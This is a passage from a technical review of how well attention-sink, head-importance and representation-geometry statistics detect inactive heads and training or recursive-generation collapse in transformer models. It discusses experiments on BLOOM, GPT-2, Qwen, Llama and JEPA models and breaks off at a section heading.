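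The evidence for this asymmetry comes from experiments that deliberately removed sinks from otherwise intact models. These experiments show that losing a sink can break a model, but not how often models degenerating for other reasons lose their sinks. An auditor with a single checkpoint cannot observe a sink disappearing. The auditor can drop the first tokens from the cache to test how much the model depends on them, but this requires measuring the change in prediction quality, which internal statistics alone do not provide.

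## Attention heads that contribute almost nothing

A model can predict text well and still contain attention heads that it hardly uses. If a high sink score reliably identified such heads, an auditor could use it to estimate wasted capacity. Researchers have tested whether it does by switching heads off, retraining them and penalising models for using them unevenly.

### When a head is silent

A head that gives nearly all its attention to the first token writes almost nothing if that token's value vector is close to zero, but the same attention weights can produce a full-sized update if the value vector has ordinary length. A head can also write almost nothing without an attention sink, by spreading its attention over value vectors that are short or that cancel out.

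In heads with strong sinks, the first token's value seems dispensable. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports the effect of setting that value to zero in Qwen3-8B. Zeroing it only in heads with a sink score above 0.75 left accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, at 75.5%, compared with 75.4% before. Zeroing it in every head reduced accuracy to 50.3%. The paper calls the overall loss negligible, which better describes Qwen3-14B, where accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.7%. In heads with weaker sinks, the first token's value evidently matters, so the attention it receives is not simply wasted.

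The same head can contribute almost nothing on one input and be active on another. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* demonstrates this with a single head trained to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce all others. The head learns to direct attention from the flagged tokens to one token with a near-zero value vector, and it still reproduces the rest. In 2024, Guo and colleagues similarly found that zeroing a head's output in Llama-2-7B could affect the loss differently depending on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that specialises in code could therefore look useless when tested only on encyclopedia articles.

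### Output length compared with attention

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored every head on six quantities: attention to the first token, attention entropy, the length of the first value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last token, and the average length of its outputs. They derived six more scores by dividing each quantity by its layer average, because typical lengths differ greatly between layers. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a given score marked as inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU.

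Using first-token attention to choose heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other scores, they could remove 12.2%. This comparison favours the alternatives somewhat, since they picked the best of eleven for each model. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to the layer, came first in eight of the 14 models. The difference was largest in the OLMo models. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, they could remove 1.5% of heads using first-token attention and 19.5% using relative output length. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, first-token attention did slightly better than any alternative.

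The threshold for first-token attention also depended heavily on the test. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set it at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, the test of physical common sense. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. Prompt length may explain part of this, because five worked examples made the MMLU prompts longer, and even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a larger share when the text is short. For relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the flagged heads were in much the same layers on both tests.

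The set of zeroed heads changed with every input, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on the prediction at the last position, so these percentages do not show that a developer could permanently delete an eighth of a model's heads.

Experiments that remove one head at a time give mixed results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found that in the deeper layers of its three models, heads with higher sink scores mattered less, and concluded that these heads are redundant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found that removing some heads with high sink scores improved the models' performance, while removing others with similarly high scores worsened it.

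### Repairing heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that sink-dominated heads are damaged and can be revived. Schallon studied BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models that encodes position with ALiBi. This method subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, using a separate fixed slope for each head.

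Schallon classified heads by their average attention to the first token. He called a head healthy up to 0.50, a sink between 0.50 and 0.95, and dead above 0.95. He separately classed heads with attention entropy below 0.50 as low-entropy. Of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model BLOOM-1b7, 242 were healthy, 136 were sinks, three were dead and three had low entropy. Few heads lay near the 0.50 boundary between healthy heads and sinks, so moving it to 0.40 or 0.60 would hardly change the counts. Across four BLOOM models, 31% to 44% of heads had collapsed by this definition.

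To repair a head, Schallon replaced its query, key and value weights with random ones and set its output weights to zero, so that at first it added nothing to the residual stream. He then froze the rest of the model and trained only the repaired heads. The first pass covered 108 heads and the second 39 more. Afterwards, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy. Training the collapsed heads for 15 epochs without first randomising their weights revived none of them.

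The repaired model predicted its training text better, with perplexity falling from 16.99 to 15.10. On other text, the results depended on the retraining data. Schallon retrained one version on a small curated collection of philosophical text, code and web markup, and another on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The C4 version went through only the first pass.

| Version of BLOOM-1b7 | Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts | Perplexity on held-out C4 text |
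|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired with curated text | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired with C4 text | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Schallon attributes this pattern to specialisation, since each version improved on its own kind of text. That is plausible, but ordinary fine-tuning on a small corpus could produce the same pattern, so these figures do not show that the revived heads caused the improvement. The head counts are also weak evidence of recovery, because a head with random weights has no particular tendency to favour the first token and could count as healthy before it had learned anything useful.

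In a control experiment, Schallon repeated the first pass and also reinitialised 18 heads in another column, 14 of which were healthy by his definition. Perplexity on the training text fell to 12.70 within a third of an epoch, lower than the 15.13 he had obtained by retraining only the collapsed heads. It rose above the original model's level after about one epoch, as the model memorised the small corpus. If retraining healthy heads also helps, the gain from retraining collapsed ones is no evidence that they were defective. Schallon concludes that the original attention patterns were one of several workable arrangements.

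Even with the control, the experiment does not establish that this attention pattern made the model worse. The control retrained healthy and collapsed heads together, used one random seed, and compared the best point in one run with a later checkpoint of another. "Collapsed" is still a fair description of where these heads direct their attention.

The explanation based on ALiBi is also doubtful. Schallon says that collapse occurs in the heads with the steepest distance penalties, but his list of slopes shows the opposite. Head 0 has a slope of 0.7071, and head 15, which is in the affected group, has a slope of 0.0039. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty multiplies a token's weight before normalisation by $e^{-70.7}$ in head 0 and by $e^{-0.39} \approx 0.68$ in head 15. A simpler interpretation is that only heads with gentle slopes can use a distant first token as a sink, so the affected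 heads may be the ones in which ALiBi interferes least.

### A few heads with most of the load

If the attention a head withholds from the sink acts as a gate, its average over many tokens estimates how much the head is used. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* calls this average the head's importance:

$$\text{Imp}_h = \text{mean over tokens of } (1 - a_h).$$

Here $a_h$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to the sink. For models with explicit gates, the paper uses the gate's value instead. It measures imbalance by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of importance across a layer's heads divided by its mean, and averages this over layers. Four heads with importances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so their coefficient is 1.15. Four heads all at 0.1 have a coefficient of zero, as do four heads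 all at 0.9. The measure therefore detects unequal use of heads but not a layer in which every head is nearly idle.

In models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, imbalance increased early in training and then levelled off. The paper calls the result head collapse and finds it more severe in larger models. It also occurs in models with gated attention, where it develops especially quickly because the gates exist from the start. These models have almost no first-token sink, so the sink rate would not reveal their idle heads.

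As a remedy, the researchers added a penalty on imbalance to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} H \, \text{CV}_\ell^2,$$

where $\text{CV}_\ell$ is the coefficient of variation in layer $\ell$ and $H$ the number of heads per layer. They trained models of three sizes with ordinary attention, a learned sink term or gates. The average score on ten benchmarks rose in all nine cases, by between 0.15 and 1.40 points. For the 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, it rose from 45.5 to 46.8. The pattern of active heads also began to vary with the subject of the text, whereas without the penalty the same few heads had dominated on every dataset.

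Applying this penalty to a finished model, Qwen3-8B, unintentionally gave nearly all heads high importance, because the dominant heads barely changed while the others became more active to match them. A revised version exempted the most important heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. With this version, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.0 on reasoning tests, against 56.5 after fine-tuning without the penalty.

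This is better evidence of wasted capacity than the BLOOM repairs, because the comparison models received the same training apart from the penalty. It still doesn't show that each idle head is a loss. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues divided the same total attention width among fewer, larger heads, sinks became stronger and perplexity improved. A strong sink can also be useful if, as Barbero and colleagues argue, it protects against over-mixing. Importance is also only an estimate of use, because it ignores the length of the value vectors and any sinks other than the first token. The paper recommends looking for tokens that receive high attention but have short value vectors.

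### Which heads look redundant

A head may also be dispensable because another head does the same work. Researchers often look for such duplicates by comparing attention rows, and Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show that the result can depend on whether the comparison includes the sink. Take three heads with these weights on the sink and two ordinary tokens:

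$$p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), \quad q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), \quad r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08).$$

With the sink included, $p$ is closer to $r$ (cosine similarity 0.996) than to $q$ (0.969). With the sink removed and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one, $p$ and $q$ are identical, and the similarity of $p$ and $r$ falls to 0.471. Across ten trained models, Papamichalis and Ruane found that dropping the sink reversed 17% to 47% of judgements about which of two heads is closer to a third. The rates were highest in the Llama models, close to the 50% expected if the judgements with and without the sink were unrelated.

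Attention entropy mixes the same two quantities. If the sink has weight $s$ and the other tokens share the rest in proportions $\pi$, then

$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi).$$

The earlier five-token row has a weight of 0.80 on the sink and 0.05 on each of the other four tokens. The split between the sink and the rest contributes 0.50 nats to the row's entropy, and the split among the other four tokens contributes 0.28. The total of 0.78 nats is low even though those four tokens receive equal attention. During the training of Pythia 1B, average attention entropy fell by about 1.6 nats, while the entropy of the non-sink attention changed by only 0.07. The heads became no more selective among ordinary tokens, although the fall in average entropy could be misread as showing that they had.

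To test whether either convention identifies heads that a model can do without, Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads with the closest match elsewhere in the model. They measured closeness by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For comparison, they removed heads at random in two separate draws. The table gives perplexity.

| Model | Intact | Sink included | Sink dropped | Random heads |
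|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 187 and 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 39 and 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30 and 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 314 and 171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 54 and 47 |

Neither convention is safe, because including the sink severely damaged Llama-3.2-1B and dropping it severely damaged Pythia-1.4B. In both cases, removing heads at random did much less harm.

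Papamichalis and Ruane prefer the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of ratios between weights. Its square is the sum of one term for the sink and one for the remaining tokens, so the two can be examined separately. With both terms included, removing 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity only from 15.3 to 18.2. Removing 20% raised it to 2,480, and removing 30% to about 51,700. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that the model can do without a few of the heads with similar sinks, but not many of them. This would reconcile the steep rise in perplexity with the experiments in which removing a single sink-dominated head did little harm.

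They also looked for a rule to predict which convention would suit a model. In the nine language models they had studied, the better choice depended on how much the sink's share varied between heads. If the coefficient of variation was at most 0.36, dropping the sink worked better, and if it was at least 0.42, including it did. (This coefficient is not comparable with the imbalance measure above. In Llama-3.2-1B the average sink share is 0.94 and its coefficient is 0.11, but the same spread around the remaining 0.06 gives a coefficient of about 1.7.)

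Papamichalis and Ruane fixed the rule before applying it to three new models. It correctly predicted that including the sink would work better for DistilGPT2, and it made no prediction for SmolLM2-135M, which lay at the boundary. For OPT-125M, which had a coefficient of 0.28, it predicted that dropping the sink would work best and that at least one of the standard methods would more than quadruple perplexity. Both predictions were wrong. The best method included the sink and compared heads only within a layer, raising perplexity from 46.7 to 57.1, and the worst method only about doubled perplexity.

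OPT-125M and Llama-3.2-1B both have uniformly strong attention sinks, but removing a fifth of the heads can do fairly little harm to one model and ruin the other. This difference did not show in the attention weights. Papamichalis and Ruane found it only by removing heads and measuring the models' predictions.

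## Training runs in which representations do collapse

Most of the models discussed so far worked, so they show only how often a signal appears without collapse. To find out whether a signal detects collapse, researchers need runs that failed and evidence of the failure other than the signal, such as a loss that rises and never recovers, output that repeats one word, or translations that score zero. They also need to know when the signal changed, because a signal that changes only after the loss has exploded gives a developer no new information.

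### Attention entropy and growing scores

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tracked the attention entropy of individual heads while training transformers on images, speech and text. In unstable runs, entropy fell towards zero while the loss oscillated or diverged, a pattern they called entropy collapse. They proved a lower limit on attention entropy that shrinks exponentially as the spectral norm (largest singular value) of the attention score matrix grows. They stabilised training by controlling the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

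An ordinary sink also lowers attention entropy, but it does not need very large scores. In a row of 1,024 tokens, one token takes 80% of the weight if its score is 8.3 higher than each of the others, which gives the row an entropy of 1.9 nats. If the gap is 30, the other 1,023 tokens together receive about one ten-billionth of the weight, and the entropy is practically zero. In the unstable runs, scores keep growing past the point where a sink would have formed, and training breaks down.

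### A low-precision fault in GPT-2

In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that begins with rounding errors. Developers often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Attention software usually processes a row in blocks and keeps its running totals in 32 bits. When Xie and colleagues kept these totals in bfloat16 instead, all six of their small GPT-2 models trained normally at first and then collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. Two runs with 32-bit totals had not collapsed by step 4,900.

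They used only the training loss to identify collapsed runs. If $m_t$ is the lowest loss up to step $t$, the collapse step is the first step at which the loss exceeds $m_t + 1.5$ and after which it never falls below $m_t + 0.75$. A run with a best loss of 3.5 nats would have to pass 5.0 and then stay at or above 4.25, so a temporary spike does not count. Because the rule uses no attention statistic, it can serve as an independent test of one.

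The statistic they monitored is based on attention scores before softmax, also called logits. At regular intervals, they ran the model on four fixed validation texts and found the largest score in every row of every head. They averaged these maxima within each layer and took the highest layer average:

$$M = \max_{\ell}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b,h,i}\; \max_{j \le i}\, s_{ij}^{(\ell,h,b)},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $h$ the head, $b$ the text and $i$ the attending token. They set an alarm at $M > 30$, based on the gap between healthy and failing runs of GPT-2, and used the same threshold for other models and faults. The table compares the first reading above 30 with the collapse of the same run, or of its counterpart without any intervention.

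| Run | First reading above 30 | Collapse | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first seed | 650 | 1,200 | 550 |
| GPT-2, second seed | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| GPT-2, third seed | 650 | 850 | 200 |
| GPT-2, fourth seed | 600 | 1,500 | 900 |
| GPT-2 with rotary positions | 6,150 | 7,650 or later | at least 1,500 |
| GPT-2 with weight gradients rounded to four bits | 4,700 | 8,500 | 3,800 |

These lead times probably overstate how early the signal gives warning. Under the rule, a collapse begins only once the loss has risen by 1.5 nats, which more than quadruples perplexity, and a developer watching the loss might react to a smaller rise. In the run with rotary positions, though, the alarm clearly came first, because the loss was still a healthy 3.47 at the time. In the first run in the table, $M$ jumped from 17.9 at step 600 to 306 at step 650. When $M$ changes this quickly, how often it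 is measured matters more than the exact threshold.

The growing scores are part of the cause. When Xie and colleagues rescaled every query and key to a fixed length after the alarm, the runs did not diverge, even though the fault was still active. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the same point did not prevent divergence. In another experiment, they left the fault in place but supplied accurate gradients for only the query and key weights, and training stayed stable in all four models they tried. Supplying accurate gradients for only the feed-forward layers did not restore healthy training in any of the four.

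The rounding errors caused damage more because they were persistent than because they were large. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the low-precision forward pass and controlled the error entering the gradient calculation. All five runs with the true error collapsed, but none of the four runs with errors of the same size and randomly scrambled signs did. Consistent errors can accumulate for hundreds of steps while the loss looks normal, which explains why signs of collapse can appear in an internal statistic before they appear in the loss.

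$M$ would be harder for an auditor to use. Rescaling queries and keys in this way limits every score to $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 8 in the small GPT-2, so a model with this design can never reach the threshold of 30, whatever its condition. Kimi K2, a much larger production model, uses a threshold of 100 for a similar purpose. One run without any fault also crossed 30 but continued to step 9,900 without collapsing. Its validation loss was 3.60, against 3.37 for a counterpart in which the alarm had switched on the rescaling, so the alarm may still have indicated a real inefficiency.

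The weights alone are no better an indicator. The largest singular value of the query matrix grew enormously in failing runs, but its ranges in healthy and failing runs overlapped. In runs with rescaled queries and keys, it reached 46.5, well above values at which other runs failed, yet none of these runs collapsed in 60,000 steps.

$M$ also does not measure attention concentration, because adding 100 to every score in a row raises the row's maximum by 100 but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Xie and colleagues did not measure attention entropy or the similarity of token vectors, so their runs establish that training failed, but not that the representations became alike.

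### Parallel token vectors during a loss plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured the token vectors and the output together. They trained a one-layer transformer to copy the first number in a list of 16 and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss levelled off early and later fell suddenly. During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but mostly repeated itself after that. The share of output symbols equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 within 50 steps, while the mean cosine similarity between the vectors at different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95.

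The vectors began to separate before the loss improved. Between steps 50 and 150, the cosine similarity and the repetition declined while the loss hardly changed, and attention moved towards the two numbers needed for each sum. Multiplying the attention weights on those positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Reducing the weights made the plateau and the collapse last longer. This indicates that slow learning of the attention pattern contributed to both the plateau and the collapse.

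Representations also collapse near the start of language-model training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and compared the last-layer vectors for eight generated tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and 0.43 at step 600.

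These vectors were nearly parallel, and the repetitive output is independent evidence that the models were doing badly. But the measurement adds less than it seems to, because anyone reading the output would have noticed the problem. A model computes its next token from the last-layer vector, so eight identical tokens will usually come from similar vectors. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities gave similar results, so repetition probably does not fully explain the vectors' similarity.

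High similarity does not always accompany slow learning. On a task whose correct answer was one number repeated, a single training step raised the similarity to about 0.5, and the loss showed no noticeable plateau. An auditor is also unlikely to receive a checkpoint from the first few hundred steps. In finished models, a similarity above 0.9 is ambiguous, since Ethayarajh found almost perfect similarity in the last layer of a working GPT-2.

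### Partial and complete collapse in translation

Partial collapse can last until the end of training in a model that still translates well. Tokarchuk and colleagues trained a large and a small transformer to translate German into English. In both, the encoder's output vectors, which represent the German sentence, became less diverse early in training. They partly recovered in the large model but collapsed further in the small one. On a 2019 news test, the large model scored 39.3 BLEU and the small one 37.8, a gap that model size alone could explain.

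Repairing the geometry helped little. When Tokarchuk and colleagues added a penalty that spread out the small model's encoder vectors, its score on that test stayed at 37.8, and its score on a 2018 test rose from 41.7 to 42.0. The damage was clearer for rare words, which gained most from the penalty on output-word embeddings described earlier. Without that penalty, the large English-to-German model's F1 score, which falls when words are missed or wrongly used, was almost zero for words seen fewer than 100 times in training. A behavioural test restricted to rare words reveals this weakness far better than an overall translation score.

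Complete collapse occurred in a different kind of translation model. Most models compare their output vector with every word in the vocabulary and learn to give the right word the highest probability. A continuous-output model avoids this costly comparison by learning only to point its output vector $H$ towards the embedding $E$ of the right word, with the loss

$$L = 1 - \cos(E, H).$$

If the model can also change the embeddings, it can give every word the same embedding and always output that vector. The loss is then zero, the lowest possible value, and the output no longer identifies any word.

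The representations collapsed when Tokarchuk and colleagues trained the embeddings along with the rest of the model. Spherical variance and matrix-based entropy fell to zero, mean cosine similarity rose to one, and the BLEU score was 0.0. Fixed random embeddings gave a BLEU score of 33.9, and trainable embeddings with a penalty on crowding gave 33.2. All three geometric statistics indicated the collapse, but a single test translation would also have revealed it.

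### Objectives that trivial representations can satisfy

A conventional language model cannot lower its loss this way, because its targets are the words of the text, and identical vectors for every context would predict them badly. Held-out loss therefore already penalises complete collapse, and in language models it can show a problem sooner than the geometry does. In the continuous-output model, the same low loss could come from excellent predictions or from embeddings that carry no information, and the geometry distinguishes the two.

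Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, have the same weakness. A JEPA hides part of an input, encodes the visible part, and predicts the vector that an encoder produces for the hidden part. Since the targets are learned, an encoder that produced the same vector for every input would allow perfect predictions. Developers usually take the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block the training signal from flowing through them. This makes training more stable but does not rule out this constant output.

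Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that text adds pressure towards collapse because a gap in a sentence often has several good completions. If $c$ is the visible context, $z$ the target vector and $\hat z$ the prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid c)\big].$$

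A better predictor can remove only the first term. The encoder must reduce the second by making the vectors of the possible completions more alike. Suppose two completions are equally likely and have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best single prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 for either completion. If the encoder gives both completions the same vector, the error falls to zero, but the encoding loses their difference in meaning. Neighbouring parts of an image constrain each other more tightly, so Dinh and Vo expect less pressure to make the vectors alike when the model is trained on images.

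To test this, they trained a text JEPA on 100,000 sentences and an image JEPA on 100,000 pictures. They estimated how much information the context vectors carried about the targets, and tracked the covariance effective rank and the cosine similarities. In the text model, the information estimate stopped rising early, while the targets still varied widely for a given context. The loss became unstable only later, as did the fall in effective rank and the shift to nearly parallel vectors. The finished text model also performed poorly on other tasks. Five runs on different samples of sentences followed the same pattern. In the image model, the information estimate kept rising and the effective rank did not fall.

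In this experiment, effective rank was a late sign of collapse, and an estimate of predictive information showed it earlier. The interval between them depends on the training settings. Dinh and Vo chose a learning-rate schedule with a long warm-up because the text model collapsed too quickly for their measurements with a shorter one. The two models also differed in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. But the text model's collapse is well established, because the model transferred poorly to other tasks, a result that does not depend on any geometric statistic.

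### The JEPA Policy audit

The most systematic search for this kind of collapse is *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained robot controllers on human demonstrations. Each controller uses the current camera images to predict the next actions and the encoder's vector for the images 0.2 seconds later. The target vector comes from the same encoder, not from a slowly updated copy. Xu and colleagues expected the action predictions to prevent collapse, because a controller cannot choose different actions for situations that all have the same vector.

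They decided on the main statistic and its boundary before the audit. The statistic, called TE32, is the share of variance outside the 32 leading directions:

$$\text{TE32} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{32} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in descending order. If 384 coordinates had equal and independent variance, TE32 would be 0.92. The boundary was 0.05, at which 32 directions hold 95% of the variance. A retrieval test checked whether predictions depended on the input by using each predicted vector to pick out the correct future from 256 candidates. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

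The audit covered 42 runs across seven simulated tasks, three random seeds, and two versions of the controller, one of which predicted only actions. Xu and colleagues examined the best and latest checkpoints of each run, 84 in total, on fixed sets of 4,096 inputs. They found no complete collapse and no general drift towards the boundary, and retrieval was far better than chance. But the encoder's TE32 reached or crossed the boundary at some checkpoints on the MokaMoka and MugMug tasks, and the predictor's did so on Tool Hang and Square.

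Some of these exceptions seem to have been harmless, since the best checkpoints of the full controller succeeded in 92.5% of trials on MokaMoka and 96.7% on MugMug. Rejecting every model below the boundary would have excluded some of the most successful controllers. The encoders of the action-only controllers also had low values on these tasks, so predicting future images was probably not the cause. Both tasks had only 50 demonstrations, and their images may vary in fewer ways.

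Xu and colleagues then trained one controller on Square without the action loss, so that only the prediction of future vectors shaped the encoder.

| Measure on Square | With action loss | Without action loss |
|---|---|---|
| TE32 of the encoder | 0.170 | 0.0014 |
| Effective rank (out of 384) | 181 | 24 |
| Cosine similarity of two inputs | 0.021 | 0.918 |
| Correct future ranked first | 52.5% | 97.6% |

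TE32 fell to about a thirty-sixth of the boundary value, and 92% of the vectors' total squared length was in a component that all inputs shared, but the retrieval score nearly doubled. Xu and colleagues suggest that the future vector had become almost fully predictable within a small subspace. A test that measured only whether predictions depended on the input would have scored the collapsed model higher than the normal one.

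The action loss evidently prevented severe contraction here, but the control covered only one task and one seed. The high retrieval score also shows that the encoder still distinguished the inputs, so the geometry does not prove that it had lost the information a robot needs. Training a new controller on the collapsed vectors would test this more directly.

The effective ranks in this table are not comparable with those computed from the covariance matrix. A TE32 of 0.170 implies that 83% of the variance lies in 32 of 384 directions, so the covariance effective rank can be at most 76. The reported value of 181 is possible with unsquared singular values, as in the centred variant of RankMe, so the researchers probably used that formula.

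In another experiment, they saved snapshots during four runs of 50,000 steps. The loss for predicting the future vector fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps, while TE32 crossed the boundary in every run. A developer watching only the loss would have thought the models were learning quickly. But TE32 later partly recovered, and retrieval was still far better than chance at the end of all four runs, so an alarm at step 1,000 would have been a poor forecast of the outcome.

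Xu and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the vectors towards equal variance in all directions, and the success rate fell on all five tasks they tested. On MokaMoka it fell to zero with every seed, although training had finished normally. They tried only one strength of the penalty, and a weaker one might have done less harm, but their results show that better spread does not guarantee better behaviour.

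### Collapse in only some of the vectors

A model can have well-spread vectors at one point and degraded ones at another. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, examined JEPAs for robot control in which a small network called a projector follows the encoder. Developers usually apply their anti-collapse penalty to the projector's output. The projector contains batch normalisation, which subtracts the average over the current batch of inputs. If every encoder vector $h_i$ shifts by the same vector $c$, the result does not change:

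$$(h_i + c) - (\bar h + c) = h_i - \bar h.$$

A penalty on the projector's output therefore cannot reduce a component that all the encoder vectors share. At the start of training, the differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the encoder vectors' squared length, and after one pass through the data they made up 3% to 5%. The encoder's effective rank was about 15 and the projector's about 20. When Sun, Feng and colleagues added a penalty on the encoder itself, both ranks rose to about 53.

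They also report that this penalty reduced the share of collapsed runs from 50% to zero over ten seeds. They counted a run as collapsed when differences between inputs made up less than 5% of the encoder's squared length, so this result does not test the signal independently. A large shared component may be harmless, because a later layer can subtract it. The point about location is more secure because it follows from the arithmetic of batch normalisation. An auditor who measured only the projector's output would miss the shared component.

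Siméoni and colleagues found a related problem in DINOv3 (2025), a large vision model trained on images without labels. The model produces one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. During long training runs, classification from the whole-image vector kept improving, while the patch vectors became less useful for tasks such as outlining objects. The similarity maps between patches became noisier, and the patch vectors moved closer to the whole-image vector. A developer who tracked classification as the only behavioural score would have missed this decline.

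Their remedy, Gram anchoring, penalises the model when the pairwise similarities between patches depart from those in an earlier checkpoint whose local features were still good. The developers could do this because they had saved that checkpoint and tested its features on local tasks. An auditor with only the final weights could compute the same similarities but would have no record of what they had been before the decline.

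## Language models retrained on their own output

Model collapse builds up over generations of models trained on their predecessors' text, unlike the failures described so far, which developed within a single training run. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models lose information about rare events in the early stage, and in the late stage they converge on a distribution that has little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

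Sampling alone can make a model lose rare words. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 of the words a model writes, and the next model is trained on 10,000 words of that output. There is a 37% chance that the training set doesn't contain the word, and a model that exactly copied the frequencies in its training data would then never write it. Shumailov and colleagues also proved a version of this result for continuous data. If each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one.

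To test the effect of retraining a language model on its own output, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the next generation trained on those continuations. Perplexity on real test text was 34 for the first model and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each training set limited this to a minor loss in performance. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably sped up the loss of rare ones.

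Researchers disagree about how far real data prevents collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that adding synthetic text to a growing stock of real text avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic text unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since *Position* (2025) finds that conflicting definitions of model collapse lead to apparent contradictions. All the evidence above concerns what the models write or how well they predict, not what happens to their internal vectors.

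### The two signals in *Silent Collapse*

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) claims that models contract internally before any damage is visible. Zhang describes silent collapse as a phase in which a model's internal state degenerates and becomes harder to repair while its validation scores stay level or improve. The scores hold up, Zhang argues, because perplexity depends mostly on common patterns, which survive longest. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) similarly warns that the number of examples in a rare category can hold steady while its most typical members disappear.

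The first of Zhang's two signals is anchor entropy. Zhang gives every generation the same 2,000 prompts and averages the entropy of its predictions. If $p_g(w \mid x)$ is the probability that generation $g$ gives to word $w$ after prompt $x$, then

$$H_g = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[-\sum_w p_g(w \mid x)\,\ln p_g(w \mid x)\Big].$$

Anchor entropy describes the model's output probabilities, not its attention entropy or activation geometry, so two models with very different hidden vectors could have the same value. Estimating it may not require access to the weights. In a test with repeatedly rephrased documents, *No Model Required* (2026) found that an entropy estimate computed from text alone fell at nearly the same rate as one based on a language model's probabilities.

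The second signal, representation drift, does use hidden vectors. Zhang averages the vectors from the layer before the output over all anchor prompts to get a single vector $z_g$, and measures how far it moves between generations:

$$S_g = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=0}^{W-1} \frac{\|z_{g-k} - z_{g-k-1}\|^2}{\|z_{g-k-1}\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $W$ is the number of generations in the smoothing window and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Zhang treats shrinking drift as a sign of contraction.

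But drift does not measure how widely the vectors spread. If the vectors of all 2,000 prompts collapsed onto their average in one generation, $z_g$ would not move and the drift would be zero. A large shift shared by all the vectors would produce a large drift without changing the differences between them. Drift also shrinks when a healthy model approaches the end of its training. Zhang leaves effective rank and other spectral measures to future work, so the paper's description of this contraction as geometric goes beyond what the two signals measure.

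### Five runs on TinyStories

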